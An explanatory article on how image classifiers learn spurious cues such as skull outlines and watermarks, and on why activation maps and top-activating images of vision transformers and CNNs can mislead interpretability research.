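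Researchers often preprocess brain scans with software that removes the skull and other tissue around the brain, which leaves a sharp outline. In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) trained networks to distinguish 990 scans of people with Alzheimer's disease from 990 of healthy people. To test what the networks used, they trained some on whole heads and some on brains without skulls. They also made black-and-white versions of the scans, which keep the shape of the brain but remove the contrast between grey and white matter. They then tested the networks on scans from two Austrian studies.

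| Scans | Accuracy on the original data | Accuracy on the Austrian data |
|---|---|---|
| Whole head | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| Skull removed | 81.6% | 72.9% |
| Skull removed, black and white (lowest threshold) | 78.1% | 58.5% |

On the original data, networks could do almost as well from the shape alone, and the attribution maps were brightest along the edge of the brain. Removing the skull raised accuracy by about ten points on these data but by less than one point on the Austrian scans. Tinauer and colleagues found that skull removal left brain volumes that differed systematically between the two sources of data, which may explain why the gains differed.

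It is debatable whether the outline is a spurious cue. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, and doctors use brain volume in diagnosis, so the outline contains real evidence of the disease. But its exact position depends on the software, and a network that relies on it may do badly on scans from elsewhere.

This study's evidence about the outline comes mostly from training the networks on altered scans, with spectral relevance analysis in a supporting role. For one of the eight types of network, which took black-and-white images of whole heads as input, the groups of relevance maps roughly matched the diagnosis. One group had relevance in the skull, where the researchers did not expect signs of the disease.

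### Ranking 1,000 classes

In the original method, a person reads the eigenvalues for each class, which is practical for 20 classes but not for ImageNet's 1,000. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) therefore gives each class a separability score. The eigenvectors of the Laplacian, computed along with the eigenvalues, give each map a position. The score is high if groups of maps are far apart relative to the spread within each group. In one dimension, groups at (0, 2) and (10, 12) would score higher than groups at (0, 2) and (4, 6), because they are farther apart but equally spread out. The researchers average the score over several ways of dividing the maps into groups, then rank the classes by it.

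They first tested the score on handwritten digits. For each digit from 0 to 9, they gave a distinctive colour to 20% of its images and trained a network on the result. To see whether the network had learned the colour, they coloured every test image. The score was high for most of the networks that had learned it. But for the digit 8, the score was close to zero even though the network mistook many coloured digits for an 8. The method can therefore miss a cue that a network uses.

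On ImageNet, Anders and colleagues applied the method to VGG-16, an older convolutional network. They manually checked the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 chosen at random. Among the highest-scoring classes, the score was a good indicator of suspicious cues. In the other two groups it was little better than chance, and even some of the lowest-scoring classes had such cues. The check also depends on the researchers' judgement of what counted as suspicious.

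The "laptop" class had the highest score because it contained many near-copies of one image. In other classes, the groups showed a watermark on images of garbage trucks, the heads of mannequins wearing stoles (a kind of shawl), and a grey border around images of mountain bikes.

A distinct group does not always indicate a problem, so a person still has to look at the groups and decide which ones matter. For "swimming trunks", the two most distinct groups were ordinary photographs of trunks, and only the third showed a suspicious cue, men's upper bodies. This class also had its highest score when the researchers calculated relevance at an intermediate layer instead of at the pixels. They suggest that complex cues are easier to separate in deeper layers, whereas borders and watermarks stand out in the pixels.

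Anders and colleagues also tested whether one could skip the maps and look for unusual activations. They added a small grey patch to a quarter of the aeroplane images in CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs. In a second version, they patched a tenth of all images and relabelled these as aeroplanes, which imitates a deliberate attack on the training data. An existing method that looks for outliers in the activations found the relabelled images perfectly, but did hardly better than chance on the aeroplanes with patches. A relabelled cat stands out among aeroplanes because it still looks like a cat, whereas an aeroplane with a patch is otherwise normal, as is a horse photograph with a tag.

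### The carton watermark

The analysis found two watermarks in ImageNet's "carton" class. One is a line of Chinese characters across the centre of the photograph. The other is in Latin letters at the bottom right and also appears in many other classes. When the researchers added each watermark to other images, only the Chinese one had a clear effect, perhaps because cropping often removes the smaller Latin one during training.

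Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, measured how Chinese watermarks affect VGG-16's accuracy on "carton" and four classes that the network tends to confuse with it ("crate", "envelope", "packet" and "safe"). When they added watermarks to a quarter of the photographs without cartons, accuracy over the five classes fell from about 82% to 76%. Only about a fifth of all the photographs had an added watermark, so accuracy on those must have fallen by roughly 30 points.

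An ordinary attribution map of a watermarked photo of a carton shows the characters and the box together. Chormai and colleagues developed a method, disentangled relevant subspace analysis, that divides one map into several. For one image position at an intermediate layer, let a be the list of activations and c the list of each activation's relevance divided by its value. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives the total relevance at that position.

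The method then divides the space of activations into subspaces, which are sets of directions perpendicular to those in every other set. If the columns of the matrix Uₖ are the directions of subspace k, its share of the relevance is

Rₖ = (Uₖᵀa) · (Uₖᵀc)

For example, let a = (3, 4) and c = (2, 0.5), so that the total relevance is 6 + 2 = 8. Along the direction (0.6, 0.8), a has a component of 5 and c has a component of 1.6, which multiply to 8. Along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6), a has a component of 0, so this direction receives no relevance. Any pair of perpendicular directions gives the same total of 8, but the choice of pair determines how that total is divided between them.

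To choose the directions, the method looks for subspaces that are highly relevant in some images and much less so in others. It scores each subspace with a kind of average over the images that gives extra weight to high values. For instance, relevances of 8 and 0 in two images average to 5.7, but 4 and 4 average to only 4. It then combines the subspaces' scores with a second kind of average, which is higher when the scores are balanced. Scores of 5 and 5 average to 5, but 10 and 0 average to only 2.5. Without the second average, one subspace could end up with all the relevance. Principal component analysis of the activations, in contrast, can pick out variation that doesn't affect the classifier's output.

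Chormai and colleagues used activations from 500 training images to find four subspaces for the class "carton". The maps of one subspace highlighted the watermark's Chinese characters, while the other three did not clearly highlight them. They then ranked the images by the relevance of this subspace. For a random pair of images, one with the watermark and one without, the ranking placed the watermarked image higher 91% of the time, compared with 84% for the best group from spectral relevance analysis.

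This comparison limited spectral relevance analysis to four groups, to match the four subspaces, and the analysis might have done better with more. Subspaces do have an advantage when a cue's position varies, because the network can represent the same characters in the same way wherever they appear. However, the researchers already knew about the watermark and chose the subspace in which they recognised it. The experiment therefore shows that subspaces can isolate a known cue, but not how often they would lead someone to an unknown one.

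### Other classes that respond to Chinese characters

Once researchers know about a cue, they can check how widely it affects a network. In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) added a string of seven random characters at a random position in each of 998 ImageNet photographs. They made four versions, one each with Chinese, Latin and Hindi characters and one with digits. For each class in 20 networks, they measured how well that class's logit alone separated the altered photographs from the originals.

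Chinese characters had by far the strongest effect. For the other scripts, the logits that rose most were mostly for classes whose images naturally contain text, such as "web site" and "book jacket". For Chinese characters, the affected classes included "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe", which have no particular connection with writing. Chinese characters also consistently lowered the logits of some other classes.

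Nearly all the networks had sensitive classes. GoogLeNet, an older convolutional network, had 285 out of 1,000. All the logits draw on the same features, so a single feature for Chinese characters can shift many of them, and a class can be sensitive even if its training photographs have no watermarks. The shift is not necessarily large enough to change a prediction.

Bykov and colleagues found features in several networks that separated the two sets of photographs almost perfectly. They also cite an earlier result that adding a transparent Chinese watermark to ImageNet's test images lowered accuracy by an average of 10.6%, so the watermark affects predictions as well as logits.

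The problem can spread beyond ImageNet, because engineers often take a network trained on it and retrain only the last layer for a new task. The new classifier inherits any watermark features. If the new training photographs contain no watermarks, the classifier can't learn from them to ignore these features.

### Deleting one patch at a time

Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, look for suspicious images without grouping maps. Their method uses the fact that a vision transformer can process an image with some of its patch tokens missing. The transformer they describe divides an image into 196 patches, each 16 pixels wide. If ŷ is the probability that it gives the correct class, and ŷ₋ₖ is the probability after patch k has gone, the influence of the patch is

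Δₖ = ŷ − ŷ₋ₖ

Deleting a token avoids the need to paint over part of the image, which can itself confuse a network. The method then uses a box that someone has drawn around the object to compare the influence of patches outside the box with that of patches inside it:

average index = (mean Δₖ outside the box) / (mean Δₖ inside the box)

maximum index = (largest Δₖ outside the box) / (largest Δₖ inside the box)

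An index above 1 suggests that the transformer relies more on the surroundings than on the object. Lapuschkin and colleagues had already used a ratio much like the average index, but calculated it from relevance instead of the effect of deletion.

The two indices can differ greatly. Suppose the box contains 50 patches that each have an influence of 0.01. Of the 146 patches outside, one covers a watermark and has an influence of 0.29, and the others have none. The maximum index is 29, but the average index is only 0.2 because the other 145 patches dilute the effect of the watermark.

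Kang and colleagues applied the method to transformers trained on ImageNet with and without labels. Transformers with the same architecture differed greatly in how much they relied on cues outside the object, depending on how they were trained. For many images in some classes, several transformers relied heavily on such cues, including watermarks and background objects. When different models depend on the same cues, the cause is more likely to be the dataset than a quirk of one model.

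Deleting one patch at a time can miss a cue that covers several. If a watermark covers four patches and the transformer can recognise it from any three, deleting one patch changes nothing, so all four have an influence of zero. Water behind a ship could be missed for the same reason. The opposite error can occur when a large object remains easy to recognise after any one patch is deleted. The influence inside the box is then close to zero, so even a small effect outside it produces a high index.

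The result also depends on the box, because the indices count everything inside it as part of the object, and most boxes include some background. The Chinese characters in the carton photographs run across the centre of the image, often over the carton, so a transformer that relied on them could still have a low score. Grouping the maps can reveal such a cue because it does not assume that everything inside the box belongs to the object.

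## When does an activation map point to the wrong part of the image?

An activation map shows where a feature is active, which may not be where the content that activated it is. Each position in a network's later layers combines information from other parts of the image. In a convolutional network most of this information comes from nearby, whereas in a vision transformer it can come from anywhere. A map that is bright on the background therefore doesn't prove that the feature detects the background.

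### The area behind one cell

The receptive field of a cell is the part of the image that can affect the cell's value. Its width depends on how wide the filters are and how far they move at each step. If the filters in layer l are kₗ positions wide and move sₗ positions at a time, *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives the width r as

r = 1 + Σₗ (kₗ − 1) s₁ s₂ … sₗ₋₁

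If a network has three layers whose filters are 3 positions wide and move 2 at a time, each cell of the last layer has a receptive field 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 pixels wide. These cells are only 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 pixels apart, so a heatmap shows each one as a square about half as wide as the area it depends on.

The difference is much larger in ResNet-50. The article's software library, *receptive field*, lists the network's receptive field as 483 pixels wide, with cells 32 pixels apart. The usual image is only 224 pixels wide, so each of the 49 cells, even those in the corners, can respond to a change anywhere in the image.

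Pixels near the middle of a cell's receptive field affect it far more than those at the edge, because more routes through the network connect them to the cell. With two layers of filters 3 positions wide, the middle pixel affects the cell by three routes and each outermost pixel by only one. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured how much a cell changes when each pixel changes slightly. The influence fell off from the centre in roughly a bell curve. In a ResNet trained on street scenes, the full receptive field was 505 pixels wide, but the pixels with a noticeable influence covered an area only about 150 pixels wide. The cells were 16 pixels apart, so this area was still about nine times as wide as the square that an activation map would show for each cell.

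A bright cell over the grass beside a cow's hoof may be responding to the hoof. In a convolutional network, the error is usually a few cells, which matters most for small objects and for cues that touch the object.

Attribution maps can also highlight parts of the image that the network cannot use. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) trained a convolutional network that could not use the lower part of the image, yet most of the CAM-type methods they tested still gave that part positive scores. This can happen with Grad-CAM, for example, because it averages a feature's gradients over the grid and multiplies the feature's value in each cell by that average. Suppose the grid has two cells, and the gradient is 1 in the upper cell and 0 in the lower cell, which the network ignores. The average is 0.5, so a feature value of 4 in the lower cell gives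 that cell a score of 2, even though it contributes nothing.

### How attention moves information

In a vision transformer, each attention layer adds to every token a weighted average of information from all the tokens:

hᵢ′ = hᵢ + Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here hᵢ is the vector of token i, vⱼ is a vector computed from token j, and the weights aᵢⱼ add up to 1. Distant patches can have as much weight as neighbouring ones. Suppose the first number in each vector stands for "floor" and the second for "pills", so that a floor patch starts as (1, 0) and a patch with pills as (0, 1). Suppose also, for simplicity, that vⱼ = hⱼ. If the floor patch's weights are 0.4 for itself and 0.6 for the pills patch, its new vector is (1.4, 0.6), so a latent that responds to pills can now be active on the floor.

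Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, describe a latent in a CLIP transformer that they named "despair". In one photograph, its value was highest on a patch of floor in the background, so someone who looked only at the activation map might have thought it detected floors. A heap of spilled pills elsewhere in the picture caused the activation. Han et al. report that the latent is active only when spilled pills appear together with a frowning face.

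To find the cause, they use a version of layer-wise relevance propagation adapted to attention layers. It traces the latent's value at its brightest patch back through the sparse autoencoder and the transformer to the image patches that contributed to it.

### Does tracing find the cause?

Han and colleagues checked the traced maps with an insertion test. They start with a blank image, add patches from the photograph in the order of importance the map gives them, and record how quickly the latent's activation returns. They summarize the result as the area under the activation curve. Take, for example, an image of four patches and a latent that activates only when both the pills and the face are visible. If the traced map ranks these two first, the activation after each step is 0, 1, 1 and 1, an average of 0.75. If the activation map ranks the floor and a wall first, the activation is 0, 0,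 0 and 1, an average of 0.25.

Across the layers, adding patches in the traced order restored the activation much faster than adding them in order of the latent's own activation. The paper's version of relevance propagation also did better than three other attribution methods. Tracing helped modestly for latents whose maps were already in the right place. The test supports tracing in general, but it uses mostly blank images, which are unlike anything in the training set, and a good average doesn't guarantee that any particular map is right.

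Han and colleagues also inspected the first 100 latents in each layer by hand and counted those whose brightest patches did not match the traced cause. Such latents were rare before layer 9, and the few there were active only on the class token. They became more common in later layers and peaked at about 14% in layer 22, where they included latents for "knight in armour" and "three". This count is a poor estimate of how common misplaced maps are, although it shows that they are more than isolated cases in late layers. With only 100 latents, sampling error alone would allow a true rate of roughly 9% to 22%. The first 100 may also not be typical of the dictionary, and the researchers acknowledge that the judgement is subjective.

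### High-norm tokens

Some background patches mislead more systematically. In 2023, Timothée Darcet and colleagues found that a small share of the patch tokens in large vision transformers have a much higher norm (vector length) than the rest. These tokens mostly appear in uniform areas such as plain background, where a patch closely resembles its neighbours. The researchers proposed that the transformer reuses these patches to store information about the whole image.

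In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the original experiments. They trained simple classifiers to predict different things from a single token of the largest model in DINOv2, a family of transformers trained on unlabelled images.

| What the classifier predicts | From an ordinary patch token | From a high-norm patch token |
|---|---|---|
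| Position of the patch (accuracy) | 45.5% | 7.6% |
| Pixels of the patch (error) | 337 | 926 |
| Class of the image (accuracy) | 50.0% | 68.3% |

A high-norm token over a patch of sky contains little information about that patch and a lot about the object elsewhere in the picture. If a latent for "dog" is active on such a token, the latent's activation map will have a bright spot in the sky.

Darcet and colleagues removed the bright spots from the transformer's attention maps by training it with a few extra tokens, called registers, that don't correspond to any part of the image. The transformer then stores the global information in the registers. But this requires retraining the model from scratch.

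*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) traced the high norms to a handful of neurons. In one CLIP transformer, fewer than ten neurons in the sixth layer were consistently very active on the high-norm tokens. The researchers could move these tokens anywhere in the image, even into the shape of a heart, by copying the neurons' activity to other positions. The location of a high-norm token is therefore a poor guide to what it contains.

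Moving a high-norm token onto a patch also removes most of the transformer's information about that patch. CLIP sometimes labels an object according to a word written on it, so an attacker can cause a wrong label by adding text. When Jiang and colleagues moved high-norm tokens onto the text, the success rate of these attacks fell from 50.5% to 7.5%.

The researchers also used these neurons to add a register without retraining, by appending one blank token to the input and moving the neurons' activity there. CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet stayed the same, whereas switching the neurons off lowered it by about 20%, so the network needs the information that these tokens hold. With DINOv2, an object-finding method located an object in 54% of the images in one dataset, up from 32% and close to the 56% for a model trained with registers. With CLIP, the figure hardly changed.

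Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, looked for an earlier cause. In a large DINOv2 model, they followed the background patches that ended up receiving unusually strong attention from the class token. Around layers 13 to 15, these patches took in a lot of information from the class token, with an attention weight of up to 0.40. Their norms rose sharply only around layer 17. Capping this weight at 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 reduced the patches' average norm from 523 to 354, 289, 173 and 124, respectively.

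The graded response is good evidence that information from the class token helps cause the high norms. It is probably not the only cause, because even with the path closed, the norms were about two and a half times those of ordinary background patches. The finding is compatible with Jiang and colleagues' account, since the neurons could raise the norms in response to information from the class token.

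### Which transformers are affected?

Darcet and colleagues had linked high-norm tokens to large models, but Baxevanakis and colleagues also found them in small ones. A base-sized CLIP model had at least as many as a much larger version. The original DINO and the smaller DINOv2 models seemed free of them. However, Baxevanakis and colleagues measured norms only at the end of each network, and Ma and colleagues report that norms in the large DINOv2 model drop sharply in its last layer. A clean map from the last layer therefore doesn't rule out high-norm tokens in earlier layers.

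High-norm tokens have different roles in different designs. In Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to small windows, they form clusters on meaningful parts of the image and preserve the pixels slightly better than ordinary tokens. In PVT, which shrinks the grid in stages, high-norm tokens predict the patch's position perfectly but predict the image's class less well than ordinary tokens do. A high-norm background patch in one of these models therefore doesn't necessarily store information about the object.

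Researchers also disagree about what the tokens encode. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* reports that latents from high-norm tokens mostly concern texture and background, while those from registers concern objects and other high-level concepts. The evidence has two weaknesses. First, it comes from one layer of the smallest DINOv2 model, in which Baxevanakis and colleagues found no clear high-norm tokens, so the 2.37% of patches with the highest norms may have been ordinary ones. Second, a language model named the latents from the patches on which they were most active. If a token on a plain wall stores information about a dog, its patch still shows a wall, so the latent may be named for the background.

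The study also found that ablating the five most active register latents changed the final patch representations by 48%, compared with 0.3% for latents from high-norm patches. But ablating the five least active register latents changed them by 47%, so the size of the change is weak evidence of what any particular latent represents.

### Misleading maps without high norms

Registers remove the high norms, but some maps are still misleading. In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) compared each patch with the vector that summarises the whole image and checked whether the most similar patch lay inside a box around the object. It did in 68.4% of images for a ResNet, 42.7% for a vision transformer and 41.5% for a transformer with registers.

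They then masked patches in the photographs themselves. The patches most similar to the summary were mostly background, and masking the most similar half did not lower the transformer's accuracy. Masking the least similar patches lowered it greatly. The transformer had apparently copied information about the object into background positions, and what the photograph showed there mattered little.

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) warns that the heatmaps of some latents can falsely suggest that a classifier relies on the background. In a DINOv2 model with registers, latents among the three most important for classes such as "rabbit", "fox" and "cat" were active almost everywhere except on the animal. When the researchers removed the animal from the image, the activation vanished. They call these latents "Elsewhere" concepts and interpret them as meaning that the object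 is present, but not at this position.

### Shifting the crop

One quick check is whether a map stays in place when the framing changes slightly. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, take two crops of a photograph, offset by one patch horizontally and vertically, and compare a latent's maps on the part both crops share. The pixels there are identical, so a latent that responds only to local content should be active in the same places.

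The movement score is the earth mover's distance between the two maps, divided by the diagonal of their shared area and averaged over the five images that activate the latent most. The earth mover's distance is the average distance the activation would have to move to turn one map into the other. For example, one CLIP model has a shared area of 13 by 13 patches, with a diagonal of 18.4 patches. If all the activation moves five patches to the right, the score is 5 / 18.4 = 0.27.

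Ro and colleagues set a cutoff for each of three CLIP models (0.14 for this one) and found that 29%, 15% and 32% of the latents exceeded it. These latents were active mainly on high-norm tokens, which often change position when the crop shifts. The check runs automatically on tens of thousands of latents, but the researchers chose the cutoffs from the shape of each distribution, so the percentages are approximate. A stable map can also be misleading, because attention may bring information from a distant object to the same background patch in both crops.

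### Testing a suspected background feature

Testing whether a feature responds to the background requires changing the background. Tracing the activation first shows which regions to alter. A researcher can then make two new versions of the photograph, one with the same object on a different background and one with the same background but no object, and compare the feature's activation in each with its activation in the original.

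| Object on a new background | Background without the object | Likely cause of the activation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | The background |
| 9 | 1 | The object, despite the bright background |
| 1 | 1 | The object and background together |
| 9 | 9 | Either one alone, or something present in both versions |

Fel and colleagues' "Elsewhere" latents depend on the object, not just the background, because their activation vanishes without the object. Conversely, if a map is bright on the object but the activation falls when only the background changes, the feature depends on the background.

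The activation should be measured over the whole grid, for example as its mean or maximum. If only the previously bright patch is measured, a high-norm token that has moved elsewhere will look like a fall in activation. The background pixels should be replaced rather than the background tokens deleted, because a transformer may store information about the object at those token positions. Without them, an "Elsewhere" latent would have nowhere to be active and would wrongly appear to respond to the background.

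A natural scene is a better replacement background than plain grey, because high-norm tokens tend to appear in uniform areas. Pasting the object onto a similar background, as in Xiao and colleagues' experiments, is a useful control, and the activation should stay about the same. Repeating the test with several photographs and replacement scenes reduces the risk that the result depends on one unusual background. If the activation consistently falls only when the type of background changes, the feature responds to something in the background, which could be its colour, its texture or a particular item.

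## When do top-activating images suggest the wrong meaning?

Even when an activation map is bright in the right place, a reader can give the feature the wrong name. Suppose that every top-activating image of a feature shows a bird on a branch. A feature that responds to birds would have such images, and so would one that responds to branches. To tell the two apart, one needs photographs that show a bird or a branch alone:

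| Photograph | Activation if the feature responds to birds | Activation if it responds to branches |
|---|---|---|
| Bird on a branch | High | High |
| Bird in flight | High | Low |
| Bare branch | Low | High |

ImageNet's photographs were collected to show labelled objects, so branches with nothing on them are probably rare in the dataset. Even a feature that responds only to branches may therefore have a bird in all its top images. Someone who names that feature "bird" will wrongly count it as core, rather than spurious, for the class "junco". A heatmap helps only if the bird and the branch are far enough apart to fall in different cells of the heatmap. The crowd workers who labelled ImageNet neurons from five images per neuron faced the same problem.

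### Several meanings and extreme values

Top-activating images can also mislead when a feature has several meanings, because they may show only one of them. If a neuron activates at 8 to 10 on cat faces and 5 to 7 on the fronts of cars, its top five images will all show cats, but it can still raise the logit of "sports car". Researchers use sparse autoencoders to separate such meanings.

Whole images can also hide how narrow a latent is. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* describes a latent in the first layer of a vision transformer that responds only to L-shaped corners that line up with the patch grid. Photographs with such corners may have nothing else in common, so the latent can look meaningless until one sees which patches activate it. A latent in a later layer responds to the foreheads of various animals, but a reader who saw only the top images could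 easily conclude that it responds to animals in general.

The images that activate a feature most strongly may also show something different from those that activate it moderately. For example, a feature might respond strongly to tennis balls and moderately to tennis courts. Someone who looked only at the top images would miss the background cue.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, criticise the practice of selecting images with a cutoff, because a slight change in the cutoff can replace many of the images and make the feature appear to mean something different. Let p(x) be how common image x is among natural images. Keeping only the images whose activation φ(x) is above m gives the distribution

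q(x) = p(x) / P(φ > m) if φ(x) > m, and 0 otherwise

They propose keeping every image and giving more weight to those with higher activations:

q(x) = p(x) exp(β φ(x)) / Z

Here β sets how strongly to favour high activations, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. This distribution stays closest to natural images of all those with the same average activation.

Suppose the imagined tennis feature has a value of 2 on 90 photographs of courts and 6 on 10 photographs of balls. A cutoff of 2.1 selects only the balls. Lowering it to 1.9 adds all the courts, which then make up 90% of the selection. With the second formula, courts make up 55% of the total weight at β = 0.5 and 45% at β = 0.6, so a small change in β no longer changes the apparent meaning.

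The researchers use an image generator to produce examples from this distribution. These cover more than the extremes, but they don't separate birds from branches. If the activation depends only on branches, neither formula changes the share of images that contain a bird among those with the same activation.

### Describing a latent without photographs

A blank image contains neither birds nor branches. Ferrando and colleagues therefore give a white image to the vision encoder of a multimodal model and add the latent's direction wᵢ to the vector hₚ of every patch p:

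hₚ′ = hₚ + α wᵢ

The researchers then prompt the language model to describe the image. This technique is called steering, and they chose its strength, α, by trying different values on 500 latents. In one example, the language model had described a latent's top images as a bird perched on a branch among blossoms. With steering, it described a dense cluster of thin branches with dark berries.

The researchers judged each description by having a segmentation model outline what the description named, then comparing the outline with the patches where the latent was active. The score is the area the two share divided by the area either covers. Suppose a latent is active on 10 patches. If the outline for "branches" covers 12 patches, including 8 of those 10, the score is 8/14, or 0.57. If the outline for "bird" covers 10 patches but includes only one of them, the score is 1/19, or 0.05.

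Ferrando and colleagues then examined the 300 latents for which the two methods' scores differed most. In many cases, steering produced a description of a background, while the top images led the language model to name an animal. They call this error contextual bias. The table shows how often it happened, including when they steered the encoder while it processed the top images:

| What the language model received | Gemma 3 | InternVL3 |
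|---|---|---|
| Top images with heatmaps | 47.7% | 41.7% |
| Top images with heatmaps, plus steering | 38.6% | 39.0% |
| Top images with inactive patches masked | 7.7% | 6.3% |
| Top images with inactive patches masked, plus steering | 4.0% | 4.3% |

Masking reduced the error far more than steering did, presumably because it hides the animal.

These percentages don't show how common contextual bias is, because the researchers chose the latents for their disagreement. Gemma 3's encoder had about 7,700 latents in use, so the errors counted here affect less than 2% of them, and the error rate among the latents they didn't choose is unknown. The 47.7% figure may also be a mistake, because the count printed beside it is 125, which is 41.7% of 300 and the same as the count for InternVL3.

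The overlap score assumes that a latent is active on the thing it detects, but in vision transformers a latent can respond to an animal while being active on the background. A description of the background will then score higher than a description of the animal, so some of the apparent errors could be correct descriptions.

Steering alone did worse on most other measures. In the test that generates new images from each description, it scored 67.5% for Gemma 3 and 65.5% for InternVL3, about 12 points below top images with heatmaps. Combining steering with those images gave the best results, 83.8% and 83.3%. But a description with contextual bias can still score well on this test. An image generated from the words "bird perched on a branch" also contains a branch, so it will activate a branch latent even though the description mainly names the bird.

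The descriptions depend on the latent. When the researchers added random directions of the same length, the score on generated images fell to about 44%, slightly below chance. However, the language model also adds content that doesn't come from the latent. Given a blank image and no steering, the largest version of Gemma 3 described a stylised bird in flight, while the two smaller versions correctly described a white space.

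Steering may be most useful as a check on descriptions from top images. These descriptions did better on generated images when they more closely matched the ones from steering. A researcher with thousands of latents could therefore start by inspecting those whose two descriptions differ.

### Low-activating and rebuilt images

*From Activation to Intervention* (Gu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the photographs but changes the latent. If zₖ(p) is the value of latent k at patch p and wₖ is its direction, the edited patch is

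hₚ′ = hₚ + (γ − 1) zₖ(p) wₖ

Setting γ to 0 removes the latent, setting it to 1 leaves the patch unchanged, and setting it to 4 makes the latent four times as strong. The edit changes only the patches that contain most of the latent's activation. A decoder then turns the edited patches into a picture, and the reader compares a version with less of the latent to one with more.

In one example, the top images show birds with pale tail feathers. The latent could respond to the colour, the pose of the tail, or flight. Raising the latent turned the tail whiter, which suggests that it responds to the colour.

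To measure whether such pictures help, Gu and colleagues tested whether an AI model could use them to predict activations. For each of 1,000 latents, they chose five pairs of photographs that were similar overall but differed greatly in the latent's activation. GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model, received some evidence about the latent and had to pick the photograph with the higher activation. Guessing would be right half the time. The table shows its accuracy for latents from DINOv3 on two collections of bird photographs, one of cars, and ImageNet:

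| Evidence about the latent | NABirds | CUB | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8% | 59.0% | 61.5% | 74.1% |
| Top images | 66.3% | 64.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
| Top and rebuilt images | 68.2% | 65.4% | 68.4% | 71.4% |
| Top and low-activating images | 73.0% | 70.3% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8% | 71.4% | 74.3% | 76.2% |

Low-activating images helped more than rebuilt ones. They raised accuracy by about six or seven points on the bird and car collections, but by only two on ImageNet. A likely reason is that the low-activating images in a bird collection also show birds, so any difference between them and the top-activating images is a good clue to what the feature detects. In ImageNet, a low-activating image could show almost anything. To test a suspected bird feature, one should therefore look at the bird photographs that activate it least.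 If they show birds in flight or on water, the feature probably responds to branches rather than birds.

Adding rebuilt images to the top and low-activating ones raised accuracy on birds and cars by another one to two points. On ImageNet it lowered accuracy from 76.9% to 76.2%, and the loss was larger without the low-activating images. With SigLIP 2, a second encoder, the rebuilt images raised ImageNet accuracy by only 0.4 points.

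The test's main limitation for spurious features is that Gu and colleagues left out every latent with more than 20% of its activation on the background. This excludes most of the features that a search for spurious backgrounds is meant to find. The test also measures prediction, so a wrong name can score well if it happens to pick the right photograph.

The edits are imprecise. When the researchers passed the rebuilt pictures through the encoder again, the latent changed in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time. The figure was 87.0% for latents of the class token, which they change indirectly through a combination of patch latents. A visible change in the picture is therefore only a clue to what the latent represents.

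They also found that two popular automatic scores barely changed when the evidence improved: the overlap score that Ferrando and colleagues used, and a CLIP score for how well a description matches the active regions. On a sample of bird latents, the CLIP score stayed between 0.202 and 0.204 for all four combinations of images, although the model's predictions from the same images improved by more than nine points. Both scores may be too coarse for features that distinguish one bird from another.

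### What people learn from example images

The first tests of how well people understand example images used ordinary neurons and channels. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed participants images that strongly activated a channel in a convolutional network and images that barely did, then asked which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. Participants were right 92% of the time when the examples were photographs and 82% when they were feature visualisations. Experts did no better than non-experts.

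Accuracy improved both with more examples and with contrasting ones. It was 73% with a single strongly activating photograph and 91% with nine strongly and nine weakly activating photographs.

Participants can score highly on this task even when they are wrong about what a channel responds to. Suppose a channel responds to branches and a participant thinks it responds to birds. The correct photograph will probably show a bird on a branch, so the participant will choose it. The task was also easy, because the two new photographs came from opposite extremes of the channel's activation.

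In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel repeated the task with nine networks and collected more than 130,000 answers. Participants were right about 80% of the time with photographs, and no newer or larger network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, from 2014. Accuracy fell sharply when the researchers tested participants on photographs with less extreme activations, because people had learned to recognise the extremes better than the feature's behaviour in between.

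Even the 80% may overstate what people learned from the top images. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced those images with ones from the middle of the activation ranking, which carry almost no information about the feature. Participants should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. They could still use the weakly activating images to rule out one of the answers.

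With the real top images, participants had scored 83% for the ResNet and 80% for the transformer, so the ResNet seemed easier to interpret. But because the two new baselines differ, the gain over baseline is larger for the transformer (about 27 points) than for the ResNet (23 points).

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier experiment that is closer to the problem of birds and branches. Participants saw two versions of a strongly activating photograph, each partly covered by a plain square. In one version, the square was where it lowered the activation most, and in the other, where it lowered it least. Participants had to pick the version with the higher activation, which requires knowing which part of the photograph matters.

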